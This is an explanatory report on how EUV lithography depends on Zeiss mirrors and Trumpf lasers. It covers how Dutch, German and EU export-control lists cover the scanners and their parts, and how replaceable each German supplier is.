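# Germany's export controls on Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers for EUV lithography

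## Who makes an EUV machine and who licenses its export

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of the most advanced processors, including those that train and run large AI models. Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, builds the machines. Two German companies supply central parts, with Zeiss making the mirrors and Trumpf the laser that drives the light source. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export finished machines from the European Union, and the German government decides whether German firms may export controlled parts from it. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to keep such machines from China, and the Dutch government has gradually expanded its rules under that pressure.

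### EUV and the older method

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and lithography is the step that draws the patterns. Light falls on a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer, and optics project a smaller image of it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Kobylinska and Pereira Martins explain on the trade site All About Industries that current machines move the mask and wafer in step past a narrow slit of light. The complete machine is called a "scanner" because of this sweeping motion.

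How fine a pattern can get depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture of the optics, a measure of how wide a cone of light they can gather and focus:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The factor $k$ stands for everything else in the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, the older method, sends 193-nanometre light through lenses, with water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, for which the formula gives a best resolution of about 36 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives a working figure of 38 nanometres for two common ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Ordinary EUV scanners have an aperture of only 0.33, but they can resolve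 about 13 nanometres because the wavelength of their light is fourteen times shorter. The newest generation, High-NA EUV, has an aperture of 0.55 and can resolve 8 nanometres. According to Kobylinska and Pereira Martins, that lets a chipmaker fit 2.9 times as many transistors into the same area.

Chipmakers can make some advanced chips without EUV. They can use DUV machines to expose the same layer several times with shifted masks, which prints lines closer together than one exposure allows. This method can produce chips of the 7-nanometre class (the name of a process generation, not a physical measurement), and ASML has acknowledged that SMIC, a large Chinese contract chipmaker, might reach 5 or even 3. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that the extra exposures lower the yield, the share of working chips per wafer, until production stops making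 economic sense. Yield and power consumption matter more for AI processors than for most chips, because AI processors are large and data centres buy them in enormous numbers. Leading AI chips need EUV in the sense that a state willing to pay for poor yields can make some progress without it, but cannot match the volume and price of a factory that has it.

### One machine, from Oberkochen to Oregon

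Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, describes the EUV system as the most advanced chipmaking tool and ASML as its only maker.

Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-optics arm of Zeiss, makes an EUV machine's mirrors in Oberkochen, southern Germany. The drive laser comes from Trumpf, a maker of industrial lasers and machine tools based in Ditzingen, outside Stuttgart. ASML assembles the scanner in Veldhoven. The laser fires 50,000 pulses a second at tiny droplets of tin, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light, and the mirrors carry that light to the mask and on to the wafer. Optics.org's *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020) also lists diamond optics from II-VI, an American firm, and puts the price of a machine at more than €120 million.

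ASML shipped its first High-NA scanner to Intel's development site in Oregon in more than 250 crates, packed in 43 freight containers and carried by several cargo planes and 20 trucks, according to Kobylinska and Pereira Martins.

EU law treats the shipment of parts from Oberkochen or Ditzingen to Veldhoven as an intra-EU transfer, because they move from one member state to another. Only the machine's shipment from Veldhoven to Oregon counts as an export, because it leaves the EU's customs territory.

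### What it means to license an export

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular recipient abroad. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the framework for licensing exports of dual-use items, which The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) defines as civilian goods, software or technology that can also serve military purposes. A scanner counts as dual-use because of the chips it helps make. The Dutch government has said it worries that advanced chips can play a key role in advanced weapons.

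Annex I of the regulation lists items that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. Most entries come from agreements in international groups, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose participating states, which do not include China, agree on what they will all control. A member state can also control other items on grounds of public security or human rights. A licensing authority in the exporter's own country decides every application. For Zeiss and Trumpf, that is BAFA, the German Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. For ASML, it is the Dutch minister for foreign trade, with applications going through the Central Import and Export Office, as Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains.

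The Dutch rule for chip equipment, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), requires the exporter to name itself, the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a declaration of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or on foreign and security policy grounds alone.

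A government can require an export licence for the complete scanner, called a machine control, or for parts such as mirrors, lenses and lasers, called a component control. The Netherlands relies chiefly on a machine control. The two overlap in practice because the entry for a machine often also covers parts specially designed for it. The Dutch rule, for example, covers the listed equipment and, in translation, its "specially designed components and accessories".

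### How the Dutch controls grew

According to a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources and was retold by Optics.org, Dutch authorities granted ASML a licence to send an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, and American officials then began a campaign against the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2018, senior security advisers reportedly raised the matter and gave him an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology.

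The United States could not block the export itself, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to do so. At the time, it could require a licence for foreign-built equipment of this kind only if American parts made up more than a quarter of the value, and a US Department of Commerce audit found that ASML's machine fell below that threshold. US officials instead pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list explicitly mentions EUV. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's export licence when it expired in 2019, and as of January 2020 ASML had still not shipped the machine.

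Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that, under US pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV tools to Chinese customers. (Kobylinska and Pereira Martins write that ASML has delivered none "since 2019", which wrongly suggests that it delivered some before.) In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV system could be operating in China. Gore-Langton reports that ASML denied this. The accusation became public through people familiar with the talks, but no evidence was published, and a machine that travels in dozens of freight containers is hard to lose track of.

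The refusal over EUV still left China the next best thing, immersion DUV. The Netherlands first required national licences for chip equipment in 2023, again under American pressure, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*. The minister published the rule on 30 June and it took effect on 1 September. For scanners with light of 193 nanometres or longer, the Staatscourant text sets two tests, and a machine needs a licence if it meets both:

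- it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, by the formula above with $k$ at 0.25;
- its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less.

The 45-nanometre test separates immersion scanners from dry ones. An immersion scanner comes out at about 36 nanometres, while a dry one, whose aperture cannot exceed 1, never gets below 48. The controls therefore distinguish among immersion scanners by overlay, which is a scanner's error in placing a new pattern over one it has already printed on the same wafer. Overlay is a sensible measure because a chipmaker who exposes one layer several times needs every exposure to land exactly on the last.

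ASML's NXT:2000i and every later immersion model needed a licence. The rule also covered several tools for depositing thin films, and EUV pellicles, the membranes that keep dust off a mask. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. The numbers are small because very few Dutch firms make such equipment.

A year later the minister, Reinette Klever, extended the licence requirement to the next, less advanced class of immersion scanners. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) required an export licence from 7 September 2024 for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which are the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The ministry expected nine more applications at first and five a year afterwards.

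For ASML, though, the change was mostly in which government it applied to, because the United States had already unilaterally required export licenses for these two models. ASML's *Announcement* (2024) calls the switch from American to Dutch licensing "a technical change" and says the company expects no effect on its finances. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) describes the step as The Hague retaking oversight. The episode is relevant to Germany because it shows an ally regaining the licensing decision by writing the control into its own law.

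In January 2025 Klever announced the next extension, which went beyond scanners. From 1 April it required licences for what the Government of the Netherlands' *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) calls a very limited number of technologies, such as measuring and inspection equipment. The list in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) is more varied than that description suggests. It includes tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, cleaning and deposition equipment, software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks, and any equipment meant to raise the hourly output of a controlled scanner by 1% or more. On its face, that last item covers upgrades for scanners already installed in Chinese factories.

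Part of the Dutch list has since moved to the European one. On 15 November 2025 an update of Annex I added the better immersion scanners, those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, along with pellicles and some deposition tools. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed these from the national list but kept scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres on it. Little changed for ASML, since the same Dutch authorities still decide its applications. But the other member states, including Germany, now had to require a licence for the better scanners too.

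In July 2026 the European Commission published a compilation of national control lists that included the Dutch one. Lester (2026) notes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that other member states may impose their own licence requirements on the items in the compilation, but they do not have to. A further update of Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026 and added, among other things, equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks, according to *Check your material master*, a notice from the customs software vendor AEB.

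ASML needs a Dutch licence to export any EUV scanner, or any immersion scanner from the NXT:1970i upwards, to any destination outside the EU, including the United States. The Dutch government says it decides case by case and has not banned any exports, but ASML has so far shipped no EUV scanners to China.

On 26 November 2026, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a US bill to make allies adopt American controls on chip equipment. He said the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

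Berlin has little role in this process. The Dutch minister licenses a scanner that already contains the German mirrors and laser, and those parts reached Veldhoven without leaving the EU. But ASML could not have built the scanner without them, which raises the question of what power they give Berlin.

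## What Zeiss and Trumpf supply, and whether anyone else could

Berlin's power over EUV lithography depends on how much ASML needs German parts. Company statements and news reports variously describe Zeiss and Trumpf as sole suppliers, exclusive partners or irreplaceable, which are different claims. A sole supplier is the only firm a buyer uses today, and the buyer may have chosen it for convenience. Exclusivity is a contractual promise that the parties can change. A firm is irreplaceable only if nobody else could make the part at the required quality and volume within the time that matters. An export control on a replaceable part loses its force once a firm in another country starts making that part, so the lasting effect of Germany's controls depends largely on how hard these parts are to make.

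### Why EUV needs mirrors

A lens has to transmit light, but no material transmits much EUV light. A photon at 13.5 nanometres carries about 92 electronvolts, enough to knock an electron out of any atom. Air absorbs this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too. A layer of silica a tenth of a micrometre thick lets through only a little over a third of the light, and a lens is centimetres thick. EUV light also hardly changes direction when it enters a solid, so even a perfectly transparent lens would barely focus it.

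Ordinary mirrors do little better. A polished surface that EUV light strikes nearly head-on reflects a fraction of one per cent. Zeiss gets around this by coating each mirror with 40 to 50 pairs of very thin layers, molybdenum alternating with silicon. Every boundary between the two materials sends back roughly a thousandth of the light. If each pair is half a wavelength thick, the wave from one pair travels a full wavelength further than the wave from the pair above it, so the reflected waves rise and fall together. With $d$ for the thickness of one pair:

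$$2d \approx \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx \frac{13.5\ \text{nm}}{2} \approx 6.8\ \text{nm}$$

(The real figure is closer to 7, because the wavelength changes slightly inside the layers.) When waves are in step, their heights add up, and their energy grows with the square of the height, so ten equal reflections return about a hundred times as much light as one. The gain levels off because the layers also absorb light, and little gets past the fiftieth pair. The best mirrors reflect about 70% of the light.

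A coating of this kind reflects only a narrow range of wavelengths. *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) gives the usable band as 2% around 13.5 nanometres. The light source therefore has to be designed to emit in the band the mirrors reflect, and tin suits this because its ions radiate strongly there.

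Losing 30% at a single mirror would be tolerable. But the light in an EUV scanner makes about ten reflections, one of them off the mask, which is itself a mirror, and the losses multiply:

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, roughly 3% reaches the wafer. Because losses compound from mirror to mirror, a supplier with slightly less reflective mirrors would be at a large disadvantage. At 65% per mirror, the wafer would get 1.3% of the light, less than half as much, and the scanner would have to slow down accordingly. Raising reflectivity from 70% to 71% would deliver 15% more light.

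### How Zeiss makes them

The shape of the mirror is harder to get right than the coating. A bump alters the light's path twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. A common rule in optics holds that an image stays sharp if the typical error in the path of the light is below a fourteenth of the wavelength, which here is just under 1 nanometre. Six mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer. If their errors are independent, the total grows with the square root of six, which leaves each surface an error $\sigma$ of

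$$2\sigma\sqrt{6} < \frac{13.5\ \text{nm}}{14} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma < 0.2\ \text{nm}$$

EUV lithography needs mirrors that are smooth to about the width of an atom. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, the largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. On a mirror half a metre across, that is about 0.06 nanometres.

Shaping a mirror to that accuracy takes repeated passes. Zeiss starts with a block of glass or glass-ceramic that scarcely expands when it warms up, because each mirror turns nearly a third of the light into heat. Machines grind and polish the block close to its final curve. Engineers then map the surface with an interferometer, which compares light waves reflected from the mirror with a reference wave. An ion beam removes material from the high spots, almost atom by atom. The engineers repeat the measurement and correction until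 the errors are small enough. The coating then goes on in a vacuum, and its layers must also be precise, because layers of the wrong thickness reflect the wrong wavelength.

A manufacturer can correct only the errors it can measure, so a rival would need Zeiss's measuring instruments as well as its polishing machines. According to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*, the instrument for the newest mirrors weighs 150 tons and holds them in vacuum chambers about five metres across. Peter Kürz of Zeiss says in the same article that no such measuring technology existed, so Zeiss developed it with ASML alongside the optics. He calls the instrument the most complex machine Zeiss has ever produced.

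High-NA EUV needs much bigger mirrors to catch a wider cone of light. The projection optics alone have more than 40,000 parts and weigh around twelve tons. At the higher aperture, light arriving at the mask and light leaving it would overlap unless it struck at a shallower angle, where the mask's coating reflects badly. To keep the angles manageable, Zeiss designed the optics to shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other. This halves the area that one exposure can cover, so a very large chip, such as a leading AI processor, may need two exposures joined together. Even a competitor that had matched the ordinary EUV mirrors would have to start again on larger surfaces, with a measuring machine that nobody sells.

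### From seed pulse to tin plasma

Because the mirrors lose so much light, the source has to produce a great deal of it. Most of Trumpf's drive laser, which the company calls the Laser Amplifier, serves to strengthen a pulse that starts at a few watts. The fullest public description is *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine*, by the newsletter writer Frontier | Winston (2026).

Two seed lasers produce infrared pulses with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. *Beam Quality of Pulsed High Power CO2-Lasers* (Kaschke, 2018), a set of Trumpf slides, describes the seed beam as low in power and high in quality. Quality matters most at this stage because the later stages amplify any flaws along with the beam. A preamplifier raises the average power to about 100 watts, and four power amplifiers in series raise it to 40 kilowatts. Each amplifier is a tube of carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen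 and helium. Radio waves add energy to the gas, the passing pulse extracts some of it as light, and fast circulation of the gas removes the heat. At 40 kilowatts and 50,000 pulses a second, each pulse delivers about 0.8 joules.

Reflection was a bigger obstacle than raw power. Some of the beam bounces off the plasma and travels back into the amplifiers, which multiply light more than 10,000 times, so even a faint reflection is enough to set them oscillating on their own and use up energy meant for the next pulse. In December 2013, Trumpf filed a patent on a way to isolate the amplifier stages. According to Frontier | Winston, the resulting module roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot. Together with work at ASML and Zeiss, it helped raise scanner output from under 125 wafers an hour, a rate Trumpf considered commercially useless, to 175 in 2020.

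The beam runs from the last amplifier through up to 30 metres of pipe to a vacuum chamber, where a nozzle fires droplets of molten tin about 30 micrometres wide. The laser hits every droplet twice. *Flashes of light in a vacuum*, an article by Kaliudis in Trumpf's magazine, explains that most of a single strong pulse would miss the droplet, which is smaller than the laser's focal spot. A weak pre-pulse therefore spreads the tin out first. Kaliudis describes the result as an expanding cloud of plasma, while researchers generally describe a flattened disc of liquid, but either way the main pulse meets a target wide enough to absorb it. This pulse heats the tin to around 220,000 degrees Celsius, producing a plasma that emits light in every direction at 13.5 nanometres, among other wavelengths, and Zeiss's collector mirror gathers some of this light.

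Physicists call the share of laser energy that comes out as usable EUV light the conversion efficiency. It is low. *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021), a simulation study, found a maximum of 4%, with pulses lasting 30 billionths of a second, and only a slow decline for longer ones. With 4% for the conversion and 70% for each mirror, and with Frontier | Winston's figures for the rest, the whole chain looks roughly like this:

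| Point in the chain | Power |
|---|---|
| Electricity into the light source | about 1 megawatt |
| Laser light on the tin | 40 kilowatts |
| Usable EUV light from the plasma | about 1.6 kilowatts |
| EUV light entering the scanner | several hundred watts |
| EUV light at the wafer, if 500 watts enter | about 14 watts |

So about one part in 70,000 of the electricity ends up as light on the wafer. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) says ASML needed 200 watts of EUV light for mass production, which alone required a laser of more than 20 kilowatts. ASML has kept asking for more power since then, because chipmakers pay for machines that process more wafers per hour.

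*EUV complexity*, a caption published by Optics.org, gives Trumpf's figures for an earlier version of its laser as 17 tonnes and more than 457,000 parts once assembled on site. Frontier | Winston puts the current version at more than 10 tonnes and 450,000 parts; the two weights probably differ in what they include. Assembly takes about ten weeks. The next generation weighs more than 20 tonnes and went into series production in 2026.

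Machinery Market reports that Trumpf's EUV division had sales of €724 million in the year to June 2025, down 23% from €943 million. ASML booked revenue on 48 EUV scanners in 2025, so Trumpf's sales came to very roughly €15 million per scanner, although the two companies' financial years overlap by only six months and the sales presumably include service and spare parts. In July 2026 Trumpf reported noticeable growth in EUV for the year just ended but gave no figure. EUV makes up about a sixth of the group's sales, so Trumpf would survive losing the business, though the loss would hurt.

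### What binds the two firms to ASML

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, confirms that Carl Zeiss SMT is the company's sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. For Trumpf, the evidence is Frontier | Winston's description of the firm as the only supplier of the EUV drive laser since 2005, with one laser in every scanner. Trumpf's customer in 2005 was Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego, and no factory was using EUV yet. ASML became the direct customer when it finished buying Cymer in 2013. Nothing suggests that a second firm has ever supplied drive lasers for ASML's production scanners.

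There is less evidence about the contracts. ASML says it has "an exclusive arrangement" with Zeiss SMT, which could mean that ASML must buy only from Zeiss, that Zeiss must sell only to ASML, or both. If Zeiss has promised to sell lithography optics only to ASML, a Chinese scanner maker could not buy them even if BAFA licensed the sale. If only ASML has made a promise, the contract does not prevent Zeiss from selling to China. The best evidence for Trumpf is a press release about a supplier award from ASML, in which Trumpf (2025) describes a "close and exclusive partnership with ASML". This is weak evidence of a legal obligation, and it also doesn't show which company would be bound.

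ASML owns a stake in Zeiss SMT but not in Trumpf. In November 2016 it agreed to buy 24.9% of Zeiss SMT for €1 billion in cash and to help pay for the research and equipment behind the high-NA optics. The size of the stake looks deliberate, because a holder of more than a quarter of the votes in a German company can ordinarily block changes to its articles. Carl Zeiss AG, which is wholly owned by the Carl Zeiss Foundation, holds the rest. Three Leibinger siblings directly own about 85% of Trumpf, and family holding companies own the remainder. ASML controls neither supplier, and both do their EUV work in Germany, so German law applies to what they ship.

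ASML writes in a risk disclosure that if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce optics for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Lawyers write such disclosures cautiously, but this claim is hard to dispute because Zeiss makes the lenses for DUV scanners as well as the mirrors for EUV. A halt at Zeiss in Oberkochen would in time have stopped all 327 lithography systems that ASML sold in 2025, while a halt at Trumpf would have stopped the 48 that use EUV.

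ASML names only Zeiss in its passage on critical suppliers. Trumpf falls under a more general warning that EUV parts are so complex and unusual that buying from several sources often makes no economic sense. ASML may have left Trumpf out only because losing it would cripple ASML's most valuable product line but not put the company out of business. ASML also describes its approach as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that it buys a part from one firm but makes sure somebody else understands it. If so, the drive laser is a poor example of that approach. Frontier | Winston reports that ASML handed Trumpf the architecture and system engineering of the whole laser because it saw little sense in keeping a large team to connect modules Trumpf had made. Trumpf now designs the complete unit, and ASML has presumably lost some of the knowledge it would need to bring in a replacement.

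### How much the two firms can produce

ASML says that Zeiss SMT's production capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. Van Gerven (2026), in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, writes that EUV mirrors take months to make, that production is not readily scalable, and that Zeiss has held up EUV scanners before. Production is hard to scale because every mirror goes back and forth between the ion beam and the interferometer. Doubling output therefore means doubling the machines and the people who can run them, and the largest measuring machines are nearly the size of buildings.

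On 24 July 2026 Zeiss (2026) announced that it was adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work in Oberkochen. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reported the opening of the first new building, four years after work began. According to Zeiss's release, though, that building holds offices, and the others will open in stages. The firm is also building a factory in Wetzlar, Hesse. An executive told Bloomberg that Zeiss could expand further if it had to.

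ASML has planned on that basis. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in a news report that SemiWiki reproduces that ASML should ship 60 of its standard EUV scanners in 2026, a quarter more than the year before, and would have capacity for 80 in 2027. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (October 2026) suggests that even this may not meet demand.

Scarcity makes the German suppliers more important. ASML installs every set of mirrors soon after it arrives and has little chance to build up a stockpile, so an interruption in Germany would affect production in Veldhoven within months. Zeiss is expanding quickly, but it is adding the optics capacity in Germany, so the extra supply does not spread the risk across borders.

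### Who else could make the mirrors

Others besides Zeiss have made EUV optics good enough to print with. In the United States, a consortium led by Intel worked with three national laboratories on a full prototype scanner, which printed its first patterns in 2001. An American firm, Tinsley, polished the scanner's projection mirrors. In Japan, Canon built a small-field research tool, and around 2008 Nikon installed a more advanced prototype, with its own six-mirror optics, at a research consortium near Tokyo. Neither Canon nor Nikon brought an EUV scanner to market, and ASML's annual report now lists both as competitors only in DUV.

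The Nikon prototype is the best evidence that another company could, in principle, replace Zeiss. Nikon understood the optics, polished the mirrors and exposed wafers with them. But its projection optics had a numerical aperture of 0.25, compared with 0.33 in today's ordinary EUV scanners and 0.55 in high-NA ones, and Nikon never had to make them in volume. Since then, the engineers who did the work have moved on or retired, while Zeiss has made hundreds of sets.

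Several laboratories and small firms still coat EUV mirrors for telescopes, research light sources and inspection tools, and some reach reflectivities close to those of Zeiss, at least on small pieces. Making a matched set of mirrors for a scanner is much harder. The mirrors are large and steeply curved, each must be accurate to a fraction of an atom's width, and all must stay aligned while the scanner moves its mask and wafer stages rapidly back and forth. Outside Germany and China, no firm is known to be preparing to make such sets for sale. In China, state-backed teams are working on both the optics and the light source.

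Any estimate of how long a newcomer would take is a guess based on one precedent. Zeiss dates an important step in Europe's EUV development to a workshop in Oberkochen in 1995, and ASML shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing 23 years later, in 2018. A follower might need only half as long, because it would know that EUV lithography is possible, could read the patents and could hire people who have done it. That would still be more than a decade, during which it would have no obvious customer, because ASML owns a quarter of Zeiss SMT and nobody else sells EUV scanners. All three claims therefore hold up reasonably well for Zeiss, with some doubt about exactly what the contract forbids.

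### Other ways to make the light

The case that Trumpf is irreplaceable is weaker, because there are several ways to make EUV light and at least one other supplier came close with the same method. In the 2010s Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of lithography light sources, developed its own tin-plasma source, also with a carbon dioxide laser and a pre-pulse. Its drive laser used a different amplifier design, in which gas flows across the beam. It reached more than 20 kilowatts at 100,000 pulses a second, comparable in power to the lasers ASML's scanners used when they first approached mass production. But Nikon and Canon were out of EUV, so the only possible buyer was ASML, which had just bought Cymer and was already working with Trumpf.

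Reviving the Japanese design would mean doubling its power, proving that it can run day and night for years, and fitting it to a source that ASML has built around a different laser. This work is slow but needs no scientific discovery. When Cymer first asked Trumpf for the laser, Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave it a 5% chance of commercial success. Within two or three years, 15 to 20 engineers were working on it. Frontier | Winston reports that by 2017 Trumpf had spent about €250 million on EUV and had some 350 people in the subsidiary that builds the lasers. ASML, which spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 alone, could afford to fund a second laser maker if it ever feared losing Trumpf, but money could not replace the dozen years that Trumpf needed.

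Solid-state lasers, which amplify light in a crystal or glass instead of a gas, would be a bigger change, but they waste less electricity. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) identifies two quantities that determine a source's efficiency: the share of electricity that becomes laser light, and the share of laser light that becomes usable EUV. The overall efficiency is the product of the two, so a laser that turns more of its electricity into light can compensate for having less of that light become EUV.

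The difficulty is the shorter wavelength of most solid-state lasers, about 1 or 2 micrometres. Laser light can penetrate a plasma only up to a certain density, which rises with the inverse square of the wavelength:

$$n_{\text{max}} \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2}, \qquad \left(\frac{10.6}{1.06}\right)^2 = 100$$

A 1-micrometre laser heats plasma that is up to a hundred times denser than the plasma a carbon dioxide laser heats. The tin absorbs more of the laser light, but the dense plasma also reabsorbs more of the EUV light and spreads it over wavelengths that the mirrors cannot use. A laser wavelength between the two seems to work best. In simulations of tin droplets, *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) found the highest conversion efficiency near 4 micrometres.

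Experiments have concentrated on 2 micrometres, where powerful lasers seem more feasible. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) studies tin droplets flattened into discs by a pre-pulse, and suggests that a conversion efficiency of 3% may be enough to match today's carbon dioxide systems in EUV light per unit of electricity. The table's figures are consistent with this. Carbon dioxide systems get 40 kilowatts of laser light from a megawatt of electricity, which is 4%, and convert 4% of that light to EUV, for an overall efficiency of 0.16%. A laser with 3% conversion would match that if it turned a little over 5% of its electricity into light. But the experiments used laboratory lasers aimed at individual droplets, and nobody has shown a 2-micrometre laser that can deliver tens of kilowatts in short pulses, tens of thousands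 of times a second, for months. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California began a project in 2024 to test one candidate, a thulium-based laser.

If a solid-state laser succeeded, ASML might still depend on Trumpf, which is one of the world's main makers of solid-state lasers and would be an obvious candidate to build it. Much of the research on shorter laser wavelengths comes from ARCNL, an Amsterdam institute that ASML lists among its key partners, so ASML would probably learn early if such a laser worked. ASML has little reason to hurry for now, because it can still get more power from carbon dioxide lasers. In April 2025 it used them to demonstrate a 1,000-watt EUV source, about twice as powerful as those in its current scanners.

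The most radical option is a free-electron laser, which needs neither the drive laser nor the tin. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets that make them wiggle and radiate. Engineers can tune the output to 13.5 nanometres, and no tin debris fouls the mirrors. Kaliudis says that making EUV light without a laser would take accelerators the size of football pitches. Trumpf has an interest in saying so, but the scale is about right. Physicists at KEK, the Japanese accelerator laboratory, have designed a machine that would produce around 10 kilowatts of EUV light, enough for a whole factory.

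xLight, an American start-up, is trying to turn the idea into a product, and in December 2025 the US Department of Commerce signed a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into it. Free-electron lasers already produce EUV light for research, so the physics is not in doubt. No accelerator has yet powered a production scanner, though, and a chipmaker would have to accept that one breakdown could darken every scanner connected to it, unless it paid for a second accelerator as a spare.

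Trumpf thus looks irreplaceable for perhaps five to ten years, and less certainly so after that. All of these alternatives would still need Zeiss's mirrors. xLight plans to supply light to ASML's existing scanners, so ASML would remain as dependent on Zeiss as it is now.

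## Which German parts are on the EU control list

EUV projection mirrors and the drive lasers that vaporise tin are hard to buy outside Germany, so a licence requirement on German exports of them would be hard to get around. EU law requires a licence to export any part listed in Annex I. Annex I covers both parts, though it has no entry specifically for either. The mirrors are covered because of the machine they go into. The laser's power is enough to put it on the list, whatever it is used for.

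### How a part gets onto the list

The code of an entry shows what kind of item it covers and where the control came from. In 3B001, the entry for chipmaking equipment, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. The other letters are A for finished goods and components, C for materials, D for software and E for technology (know-how). The digit after the letter gives the origin of the control. A 0 means the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a 2 means the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on controls against the spread of nuclear weapons. A 5 marks controls that EU member states support but no international group has adopted unanimously.

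Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, which takes part, can block updates. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that Russia has done so since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that several EU states, including Germany, have adopted national lists. In 2025 the Commission added many of the blocked items to Annex I. It can amend the list without new legislation, but the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes.

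In the text that the European Commission (2025) published that November, the heading of 3B001 ends with the words "specially designed components and accessories therefor". The heading governs everything beneath it, so a part specially designed for a listed machine is itself a listed item, even though no line describes it. Item 3B001.f.1 covers scanners, along with older machines that expose a wafer field by field without sweeping, if they meet either of two tests:

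- their light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres;
- they can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, according to a formula in the entry.

An EUV scanner, which uses light at 13.5 nanometres, easily meets the first test. That test doesn't depend on the machine's performance or its maker. A slow prototype counts as much as a High-NA scanner, and so do its parts. A mirror designed for a Chinese EUV scanner is on the list just as one designed for an ASML scanner is.

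Most of the legal difficulty lies in the words "specially designed", which neither the EU regulation nor the Wassenaar Arrangement defines. American export law defines the term to cover, roughly, parts whose properties are specifically responsible for the controlled performance and parts developed for use in a listed item. It excludes items such as ordinary screws and parts equivalent to those in unlisted products. German exporters have no such checklist, so they must judge for themselves whether a part is specially designed or ask BAFA for a written opinion.

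### Mirrors, blanks and a mask-inspection tool

A projection mirror clearly counts as specially designed for lithography equipment. Zeiss computes its curve for one position in one model of scanner and coats it for one wavelength arriving at particular angles, so it is useless for anything else. The drafters' intention is also clear, because entry 6A004 of Annex I, which covers high-performance optics in general, refers to 3B001 for mirrors specially designed for lithography equipment.

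The collector mirror counts as a component of the scanner, although an exporter could argue that it belongs to the light source, where it sits ahead of the scanner's other optics. The scanner cannot expose anything without the source, and 3B001.f.1 identifies the machine by its light source. The collector is also specific to one design, because its shape depends on the distance between the tin droplets and the point where the light enters the scanner. Tin gradually dirties these mirrors, so chipmakers have to replace them. A replacement shipped on its own from Germany to a factory in Taiwan is as much a listed item as the collector inside a new machine.

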